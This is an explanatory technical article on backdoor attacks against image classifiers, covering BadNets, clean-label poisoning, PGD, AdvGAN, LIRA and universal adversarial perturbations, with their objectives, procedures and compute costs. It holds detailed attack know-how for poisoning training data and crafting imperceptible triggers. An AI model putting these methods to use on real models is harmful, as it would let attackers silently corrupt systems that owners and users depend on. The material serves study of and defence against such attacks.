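# Imperceptible Backdoor Triggers: How They Are Built and What They Cost to Compute

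## Backdoors, triggers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a road sign or a breed of dog. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into the classifier and that appears only when the picture contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as any other classifier, but it gives a picture with the trigger a label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "backdoor pattern" for the trigger.

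The first backdoor triggers were easy to see. Later researchers looked for triggers that people overlook, and drew most of their methods from older work on adversarial perturbations, which fool networks without needing a backdoor. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because they share much of their mathematics.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started with a small network that reads the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of grey 28-by-28-pixel images in ten classes. They copied a random share of the training images and lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They gave the copies a wrong label (for example, a 1 labelled as a 5), added them to the training set and retrained the network. They kept the same architecture and close to ordinary training, although for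 some attacks they had to change the step size and the batch size before the training error would settle.

They did this for all 90 pairs of source digit and target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of the original network, which classified 99.5% of digits correctly. At most 0.09% of the images with the bright pixel failed to get the attacker's label. In a variant where the attacker's label for each digit was the next digit up, the failure rate averaged 0.56%, and some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but also increased errors on clean images.

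Why does ordinary training install the thing? Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the trainer's task as one sum to minimise:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y′)

Here f is the network, and the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. The left-hand sum covers the clean images x with their labels y, and the right-hand sum covers the poisoned images x′ with their labels y′. The trainer adjusts the network's weights to make the total small. The total is smaller for a network that recognises the trigger than for one that ignores it, so an attacker can plant the backdoor by contributing poisoned data, without changing the training procedure.

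Researchers measure a backdoor attack by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to that class, while the formula in a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes them. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 0% under the first definition and 10% under the second, which matters when an attack is weak.

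Gu and colleagues then moved to photographs of US road signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Each of the three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the clean network. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, but it no longer produced a label chosen by the attacker.

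### Clean labels, and what the attacker controls

A person inspecting a BadNets training set could spot the poisoned images by their visible mark and wrong label, such as stop signs with yellow squares labeled as speed-limit signs. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. (Guo and colleagues call the BadNets style "corrupted-label", and Abbasi and colleagues call it "dirty-label".) Vassilev and colleagues treat clean labels as a realistic limit on the attacker's power, since a security company may accept suspicious files from anybody but label them with its own tools. Because of this limit, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images.

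It is not obvious how a correctly labelled image can teach a network anything wrong. One mechanism is the feature collision, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, set out as follows. Let f(x) now stand for the activations of an inner layer, the network's own description of the image x; the space of such descriptions is called feature space. The attacker takes an ordinary training image b and a test image t from another class, and looks for the image x that minimises

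‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The left-hand term pulls the description of x towards that of t, while the right-hand term, with a weight β, keeps the pixels of x near those of b. A person looking at x therefore sees an image like b and agrees with its label, but the network trains on a description close to that of t under the label of b. In this basic form, the attack makes the network misclassify one chosen test image and uses no trigger. Hidden-trigger attacks adapt the method to backdoors.

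What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker controls, and three cases recur in the literature. In the first, the attacker supplies some of the training data, for instance by leaving doctored photographs where a web crawler will collect them. In the second, the attacker trains the whole model, for instance as a contractor for a customer who lacks the computing power, and can change the labels, the loss and the training settings. In the contractor scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer checks only the accuracy on held-out clean images, and a good backdoor passes this check because it is built to preserve that accuracy. In the third, the attacker has no part in training and alters only the images given to the finished model.

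Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker plants the backdoor through the training data and later adds the trigger to the test data.

### A flaw the model has, and a flaw somebody installs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from a model, that makes that model err even though nobody has tampered with its training. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, and the attacker needs to alter only the test images. Gu and colleagues call such perturbations "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own backdoor attack introduces the fault. A backdoor attacker can pick almost any trigger and then train a model to respond to it, while an attacker using adversarial perturbations must search for a change that works on an existing model.

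One road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues separates the effect of the sticker itself from the effect of backdoor training. They trained a network to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square sticker. The stickers lowered a clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. The sticker therefore reduces accuracy even without a backdoor, presumably because it covers part of the sign, and the training accounts for the rest of the drop.

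The same control matters much more when attackers use adversarial perturbations as triggers. AdvGAN, which trains one network to produce perturbations against another, was first developed to fool ordinary models. So was the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a model on most images. If such a pattern serves as a trigger, some of its success may come from a flaw the model already had, and only a test on a clean model can show how much. Some attacks deliberately combine backdoors and adversarial perturbations. Abbasi and colleagues describe one, AdvTrojan, that needs both a poisoned model and a specially computed perturbation at test time.

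"Hidden" is another word that covers several situations. An attack can escape notice in the training set, at test time, or in both places.

| Where the attack is hidden | What a person sees in the training data | What a person sees at test time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A visible patch and a wrong label | A visible patch | BadNets |
| In the training data | A natural image with a fitting label | A visible patch | Hidden-trigger attacks |
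| At test time | A natural image with a wrong label | A natural image | A faint trigger with changed labels |
| In both | A natural image with a fitting label | A natural image | A faint trigger with clean-label poisoning |

The row an attacker needs again depends on what the attacker controls. A contractor's customer may never see the training images, so concealing the trigger in them helps the contractor little. An attacker who slips images into another party's collection may depend entirely on concealment.

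### Changing an image by gradient descent

To train a network, the trainer keeps the images fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at a given pixel shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss.

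The attacker's changes also need a limit, because unlimited changes would make the attack trivial. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel may differ from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget above 0.5 would let an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, which would defeat any classifier. They chose the limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and said they wanted better ones. A small ε makes a change hard to see on most images, but it does not measure what people notice.

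The simplest attack within a budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh for each:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. The formula ascends the loss for the true label, which is the same as descending its negative, hence "descent" in the name. An attacker targeting a particular class uses the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

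For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point inside the budget. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 120, so it must stay between 112 and 128, and the random start puts it at 117. If the gradient at this pixel is positive for six steps, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The other 3,071 values in the image have been changing too, and by the seventh step the gradient at this pixel has turned negative, so the pixel ends at 126. If the gradient at the original image was also positive, FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 in one step.

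Those corrections make PGD a stronger attack than the one-step FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such changes and that scored 87.3% on clean images. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that the one-step attack understates how vulnerable a model is. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached much the same loss nearly every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture remains unproven, but PGD is still the usual benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

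### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass runs a network on an image. A backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to compute gradients, and by a common rule of thumb it takes about twice as much computation. FGSM uses one of each per image, and seven-step PGD uses seven of each. Counting passes measures computation in a way that does not depend on the hardware.

Much more computation can make an attack only slightly stronger. On MNIST, 40 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of an attack-resistant network to 93.2%. The strongest version that Mądry and colleagues ran, with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, reduced it to 89.3%. This version required 2,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image instead of 40, a fiftyfold increase that lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points.

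Comparing methods by their number of passes is fair only when they use the same network and image size. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. BTSR contains photographs of Belgian traffic signs, sorted by type. The common version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually take these in at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

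Stamping the BadNets patch on an image takes no forward or backward passes, but training a model to respond to it takes many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training on them for 100 epochs takes five million pairs of passes. Making 500 poisoned images with seven-step PGD would take 3,500. An attacker who only supplies data leaves the training to the victim, who was going to train a model anyway, while an attacker who trains the model has to do all of it. PGD also needs gradients from a model, so an attacker who cannot see inside the victim model needs a surrogate, a stand-in whose gradients are close enough to be useful. A public network may work. If none does, the attacker has to train a surrogate, which can take as much computation as training the victim model.

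## AdvGAN and backdoors with a trained trigger generator

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image, and each time the attacker needs a model's gradients. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which does most of this work in advance by training a second network, the generator, to take an image and output a perturbation for it.

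AdvGAN attacks models that are already trained and plants no backdoor, so it matters to backdoors indirectly. Later researchers trained a similar generator together with a classifier, or used one to poison a training set, and the generator's output served as the trigger.

### The three networks and their losses

The "GAN" in AdvGAN stands for generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks: a generator that produces images, and a discriminator that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the image is probably real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator so that real images score higher and generated ones lower, and updating the generator so that its images score higher. If training goes well, the generated images come to resemble real ones.

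AdvGAN keeps the generator G and the discriminator D and adds the victim model f, a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. Xiao and colleagues call f the target model. The generator takes an ordinary image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), an array of the same size as the image. The altered image, x + G(x), goes to both the discriminator and the victim model.

Training needs a number for how well the altered image does its work. The adversarial loss measures how far the victim model is from giving the label that the attacker wants:

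L_adv = E ℓ( f(x + G(x)), t )

Here t is the target class, ℓ is a classification loss, and E is the average over the training images. For ℓ, Xiao and colleagues used a margin loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. It is the highest score the model gives to any class other than t, minus its score for t, or zero if the difference is negative. If "dog" has the highest score, 5, and the target class "ship" scores 2, the loss is 3. Once "ship" overtakes "dog", the loss is zero, and a stronger perturbation can't lower it further.

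The GAN loss measures how well the discriminator separates altered images from ordinary ones:

L_GAN = E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

If the discriminator scores ordinary images at 0.9 and altered ones at 0.1, the loss is about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and scores everything at 0.5, the loss is about −1.39. The discriminator is therefore trained to raise the loss, and the generator to lower it. Xiao and colleagues drew the ordinary images from the attacked image's original class, so an altered 3 has to resemble other 3s, not just any digit. In their experiments they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which make GAN training more stable.

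The hinge loss keeps the perturbation small:

L_hinge = E max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The norm ‖G(x)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, and c is a bound the attacker picks. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a norm of 2.8, so the hinge loss is 0 with c = 3 and 0.8 with c = 2. The hinge loss is a soft limit on the whole perturbation, whereas the budget ε is a hard limit on each pixel. To compare AdvGAN fairly with other attacks, Xiao and colleagues also applied a per-pixel limit of 0.3 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

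The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

Training adjusts the generator to minimise L and the discriminator to maximise it. A larger α gives more weight to realism, and a larger β gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small, relative to the attack's success.

### What one training step computes

Xiao and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. The usual GAN schedule updates the discriminator and the generator once each per batch.

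In the discriminator's update, which doesn't use the victim model, the generator produces a perturbation for each image in the batch, and the discriminator scores the original and perturbed images. A backward pass through the discriminator then gives the gradients for its weights.

Each generator update passes the altered images through the victim model to compute L_adv and through the discriminator to compute L_GAN. Backpropagation carries the gradient of each loss back through its network to the pixels of the altered images, where the two gradients are added to that of the hinge loss, which depends only on the perturbation. The sum is then backpropagated through the generator, and only the generator's weights change.

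FGSM and AdvGAN both compute the same kind of gradient, through the victim model back to the image's pixels. FGSM uses it only to alter that image, while AdvGAN uses it to update the generator, which also improves the perturbations for later images.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the victim model or the discriminator. Generating a new perturbation takes one forward pass through the generator and no gradient computation. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because AdvGAN needs full access to the victim model's architecture and weights only while the generator trains, whereas a white-box attack has that access throughout.

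However, the generator is trained against a particular victim model and may lose most of its effect if the owner retrains that model. The objective as written also fixes a single target class, so a different target would require a different generator.

### Attacking a model through its answers alone

Many owners let outsiders query a model but keep its weights to themselves. An attacker then has no gradients to train a generator with. Xiao and colleagues got round this by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The attacker collects images that the hidden model b has not trained on, sends them to b, and trains a surrogate model f to minimise

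E H( f(x), b(x) )

where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the surrogate's class probabilities are from those of b. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against the surrogate and uses the resulting generator on b. Xiao and colleagues call this version static distillation.

The attack barely worked on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, gave only 10.3% of altered images the attacker's label. A network that ignored the perturbations would score about the same if the test images included the target class.

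The surrogate has learned to agree with b only on ordinary images. Neither model was trained on images like the ones the generator alters, so the two may disagree on them. The generator can then become very good at exploiting quirks that only the surrogate has. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Xiao and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as model C, one of their three MNIST models. The attack using static distillation succeeded on 87.3% of images against model C, compared with 66.6% and 30.7% against the two models with different architectures.

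Their remedy, dynamic distillation, trains the surrogate and the generator in turns. With the surrogate fixed, the generator and the discriminator train on the full objective. Then, with the generator fixed, the attacker sends the newly altered images to b and trains the surrogate to minimise

E H( f(x), b(x) ) + E H( f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)) )

Each round corrects the surrogate's errors on the images where the generator has been exploiting them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, attack success rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. Each round also requires new queries to b about altered images.

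| Victim model | Accuracy on ordinary images | AdvGAN trained on the victim's gradients | Dynamic distillation | Static distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

### How well AdvGAN worked

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's image input with random noise and activations from the victim model's last convolutional layer. They report slightly higher success rates (98.4%, 97.2% and 99.92% on the three models in the table). However, their generator aims for any wrong label, which is easier than aiming for a chosen one, and it needs the victim model's activations for every new image.

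Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each loss contributes, on MNIST with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. With only the adversarial loss and a plain penalty on ‖G(x)‖₂, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. That objective resembles the one Baluja and Fischer used in 2017 to train a perturbation generator without a discriminator. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised success to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

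The hinge loss helps because it leaves the perturbation free up to the bound c, whereas a plain penalty always pulls it towards zero. The gain from the discriminator is more surprising, since the discriminator was there to make the altered images realistic, and one would expect an extra requirement to reduce the attack's success. The experiment covers one small dataset and does not establish why success increased instead.

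AdvGAN also worked on larger images. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Inception-v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They altered 100 images of 299 by 299 pixels, changing each pixel by at most 0.01, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. All 100 attacks succeeded. The researchers then showed 50 paid workers pairs of original and altered images, for two seconds a pair, and asked which image looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 judgements, about what guessing would give. They were asked only about realism, though, and someone who knew what to look for might do better.

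AdvGAN did much worse when Xiao and colleagues trained its generators on ordinary models and then attacked versions that had undergone adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with correct labels to the training set. Its success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10, though it still beat both FGSM and a slower optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. One of the three defences tested was the iterative training of Mądry and colleagues, so Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) overstate their objection in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the defended models had trained only on FGSM examples. They are right, however, that AdvGAN's advantage might not extend to other defences.

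AdvGAN also took first place in a public contest to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. It cut the network's accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD cut it to 93.66% in the same comparison. This lead depends on how long PGD runs, since Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack did nearly as well on an MNIST network of this kind.

### Why an AdvGAN perturbation is not a backdoor trigger

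AdvGAN does not change the victim model. A perturbation from AdvGAN would become a trigger only if someone trained a classifier on images that contain it.

The literature does not always distinguish adversarial perturbations from backdoor triggers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, compared AdvGAN with their own trigger, a random pattern of pixels. They call the perturbations from attacks like AdvGAN "triggers", though they note that these attacks install no backdoor.

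They also wrongly class AdvGAN as input-agnostic in their introduction, meaning that one perturbation serves every image. This contradicts their own survey of related work, which describes a generator that produces a trigger for any given image. Although one AdvGAN generator serves every image, the method is input-specific because the generator's output G(x) depends on the image x, so two photographs of dogs get two different perturbations. This makes more work for the attacker, who has to run a network on each picture, whereas an input-agnostic pattern is a stored array that only has to be added.

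### LIRA: training the trigger and the classifier together

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to build an actual backdoor. The attacker trains the whole model, like the contractor in the BadNets scenario, and so has far more control than AdvGAN requires. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's training set cannot carry out LIRA as described.

Earlier backdoor attacks settled on a trigger first and trained the classifier afterwards. In LIRA the trigger is itself something to learn. The altered image is

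T(x) = x + g(x), with no pixel of g(x) larger than ε

where g is the generator. A rule η assigns each altered image its false label. In an "all-to-one" attack, η gives every image the same target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, it gives each image the class after its true one, as in the BadNets variant that turned each digit into the next.

The classifier's weights minimise

Σ [ α L(f(x), y) + β L(f(T(x)), η(y)) ]

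Apart from the weights α and β, which Doan and colleagues both set to 0.5, this is the sum that Guo and colleagues wrote down for backdoor training in general. The new part is a condition on the generator. For whatever classifier f currently is, the generator has to minimise

Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y))

The training problem is therefore one minimisation nested inside another. Each candidate classifier has its own best generator, and training looks for the classifier that does best when paired with that generator. Solving the inner problem completely at each step would take far too long, so Doan and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and training the generator.

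LIRA has no discriminator and keeps the trigger faint with the cap ε alone, whereas AdvGAN uses both a discriminator and a hinge loss for this. LIRA's generator and classifier both push the loss on triggered images down, while the two networks in a GAN push the same loss in opposite directions, so Doan and colleagues' comparison of LIRA to a GAN is loose. The conflict in LIRA is between lowering the loss on triggered images and keeping the classifier accurate on clean ones. If the triggered images become easy too early, the classifier can get stuck before it has learned to classify clean images well.

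The training procedure has two stages that deal with this. In the first stage, the attacker keeps two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training, and does the following with each batch:

1. The classifier takes a trial step on clean images and on images altered by the copy in training.
2. The copy in training takes a step that lowers the trial classifier's loss on altered images.
3. The attacker discards the trial step, and the actual classifier takes its own step on clean images and on images altered by the frozen copy.

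At the end of each epoch, the updated copy of the generator replaces the frozen one. The classifier therefore trains on a trigger that stays fixed for the whole epoch, while the generator trains against a classifier one step ahead of the current one. The first stage lasts 50 epochs.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the generator and trains only the classifier, still on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Doan and colleagues added this stage because the alternating scheme alone did not reach the classifier's best clean accuracy on datasets other than MNIST. A classifier reaches that accuracy in two or three epochs on MNIST but needs several hundred on the others.

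The LIRA paper tests the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It compares LIRA with WaNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, LIRA | Success, all-to-one: LIRA / WaNet | Success, all-to-all: LIRA / WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 100% / 99% | 94% / 93% |
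| GTSRB | 99% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58% | 100% / 99% | 59% / 58% |

The clean accuracy is close to that of a classifier trained without a backdoor. Attack success drops to 59% on Tiny ImageNet, partly because an all-to-all attack requires the network to recognise the true class before it can output the next one, and this network recognises the true class only 58% of the time.

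Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005 throughout. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, compared with 8 levels in the CIFAR-10 tests of AdvGAN. They also tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and found no significant difference in performance. On that scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round such a small trigger away, so it could only work if the input reached the network as unrounded numbers.

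People could not pick out the triggered images. Doan and colleagues explained the attack to 40 participants and showed each of them 25 traffic signs and a triggered version of each. The participants took 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the genuine ones for genuine. For WaNet, the figures were 38.6% of the triggered images and 82.6% of the genuine ones.

These results don't include a test of the generator on a clean classifier, and nothing in LIRA's objective stops the generator from using weaknesses that a clean classifier would also have. Because the classifier also trains on the altered images, most of the 100% success is probably due to the backdoor, especially since the budget is so small.

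### Generators for attackers who only supply data

LIRA requires full control of training, a serious restriction that later designs have loosened. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter some training images and their labels but knows nothing about the victim model. In place of the victim's gradients, the attacker uses a clean, publicly available ImageNet network. The goal is to give a single victim model a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper calls this a "universal" backdoor, but it is unrelated to universal perturbations, which work on most images.

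If each class needed 120 poisoned images, the attacker would have to poison about a tenth of the training set. To reduce this number, Lin and colleagues try to make the triggers of similar classes reinforce one another. They run sample images through the downloaded network and reduce each class to a code of 50 zeros and ones that records how its average features differ from the average of all classes. Two classes are neighbours if their codes differ in fewer than five places. The generator is a graph convolutional network, which passes information between neighbours, and it outputs one noise pattern T for each class.

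For a target class t, the generator minimises

(1 − β) · max(0, p − PSNR) + β · CE( f(x + T), t )

CE is the cross-entropy loss and f is the downloaded network. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how close the altered image is to the original, and a higher value means a fainter change. The threshold p is 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Like AdvGAN's hinge loss, the PSNR term is zero once the image is above the threshold. It dominates the loss below the threshold because β is 0.01. This method doesn't use a discriminator either.

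Once the generator is trained, the attacker adds its patterns to a few training images and gives those images the matching target labels. The victim then trains a model on the poisoned data. Lin and colleagues report success rates of up to 91.3%, with as little as 0.16% of the training set poisoned. In a set of about 1.3 million images, 0.16% is about 2,000 images, or two for each class.

Two pictures per class is very few to teach a network a new behaviour, and the generator's objective may partly explain why so few were enough. The generator learns to make patterns that fool a clean network, so each pattern is already an adversarial perturbation aimed at one class before any poisoning. In the main experiments, the downloaded network and the victim model were both ResNet-18, so a victim trained on clean data might well share some of the same weaknesses. Some of the 91.3% may therefore be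 due to those weaknesses rather than the poisoning.

IU also gives up LIRA's image-specific triggers. All images aimed at the same class carry the same pattern, so the generator is no longer needed once it has produced the 1,000 patterns.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) restricted the attacker further in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Their attacker can change labels but not images, like a dishonest annotator. They did train their generator with a discriminator. The generator takes an image, its true label and a switch set to 0 or 1, and outputs a realistic version of the image for each setting. A third network must identify the setting from the output, which steers training towards a natural variation that a classifier can pick up easily, such as background colour. The attacker then finds the real training images that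 most resemble the "1" setting and relabels them as the target class. On CIFAR-10, mislabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class, about 225 pictures, gave a success rate of 97.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The generator's objective includes no victim or surrogate model, so the attack does not depend on a perturbation that fools an existing classifier. The altered picture looks natural by itself, but the change is no longer faint, and a person comparing it with the original could see the difference.

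## Universal adversarial perturbations and their use as triggers

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any image, whereas AdvGAN and LIRA require running a generator on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found UAPs for six ordinary ImageNet classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), and other researchers later used such patterns as backdoor triggers.

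### The original algorithm

The attacker starts with a sample of images and looks for one perturbation v that changes the model's label for most of them, while no pixel of v exceeds the budget ε. The share of images whose label changes is the fooling rate. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image x. If the model already gives x + v a different label from x, move on to another image.
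3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that pushes x + v into another class.
4. Replace v with Π(v + r), where the projection Π cuts every pixel of the perturbation back to the budget.
5. At the end of each pass through the sample, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the chosen value, and start another pass if it has not.

Suppose a pixel of v is at +8 brightness levels and the next image needs another +5. With a budget of 10, the projection sets the pixel to +10 instead of +13, so the image may keep its old label. A change that works for one image can also undo the effect on an earlier one. The algorithm therefore makes several passes, but Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that it is not guaranteed to reach the chosen rate.

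They also criticise the fooling rate because it counts any change of label, so an image counts as fooled even if v corrects the model's mistake. The fooling rate also ignores which wrong label the model gives, so it's a weaker standard than a backdoor's attack success rate.

### Finding the smallest push

Step 3 uses DeepFool, an attack on single images that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had published a year earlier. The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and a linear score, w·x + b, whose sign decides the class. The boundary between the classes is flat, and the shortest way to it is at a right angle:

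r = −( score / ‖w‖² ) · w

If an image has two pixels, with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, then ‖w‖² is 25 and r is −0.4 times (3, 4), or (−1.2, −1.6). Adding r lowers the score by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, which moves the image exactly to the boundary. The length of r is 2.

A neural network's decision boundaries are curved. DeepFool approximates them as flat near the current image, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. In the experiments, this usually took fewer than three steps. DeepFool finally lengthens the perturbation by 2% to carry the image over the boundary.

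With more than two classes, the image has a boundary with each of the other classes, and DeepFool heads for the nearest. It estimates the distance to class k as

(score of the current class − score of k) / ‖∇(score of k) − ∇(score of the current class)‖

Suppose a model scores a picture 8 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 3 for "ship". If the norm in the denominator is 4 for "cat" and 20 for "ship", the distance is 0.5 to "cat" and 0.25 to "ship". DeepFool pushes the picture towards "ship", even though "cat" has the higher score, because the score for "ship" responds much more strongly to changes in the pixels.

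These estimates take a lot of computation. Each class's score needs its own backward pass, so a single DeepFool step on an ImageNet model takes 1,000 of them unless the attacker considers only the highest-scoring classes. But DeepFool produces small perturbations, about a fifth the size of FGSM's in one comparison and a tenth or less on ImageNet. Small perturbations help in building a UAP because all the images share one perturbation budget.

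### One pattern against six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a UAP for each of the six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. Each UAP could change a pixel's brightness by at most 10 levels out of 255. They tested each one on 50,000 other images, both on the network it was computed for and on the other five.

| Network used to compute the UAP | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five |
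|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The right-hand column matters most for backdoors because an attacker who cannot see the victim model has to compute the UAP on a surrogate. Judging by these figures, much of the effect seems to carry over to another architecture. However, all six networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same dataset, which favours transfer.

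The algorithm also needs little data. A UAP computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of unseen images. Processing the images in a different order gives a different UAP, so an attacker can make many UAPs for the same network. Five UAPs made this way for GoogLeNet looked similar but were nearly orthogonal as vectors.

With this algorithm, the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the model assigns. The researchers found that GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images one of a few dominant labels, and they suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images. A backdoor attacker usually wants a particular target class, so they have to change the algorithm's objective.

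Universal perturbations are also somewhat less stealthy than per-image ones. Shafahi and colleagues note that a budget of 2 levels is often enough to badly degrade an ImageNet classifier when each image gets its own perturbation, while published UAPs typically use 10.

### Why different images share a weakness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared UAPs with random perturbations of the same norm, 2,000, which is about 4% of the norm of a typical image. On CaffeNet, a single UAP had a fooling rate of 85% across images of many different subjects, while random perturbations had a rate of 10%. They estimated that a random perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images.

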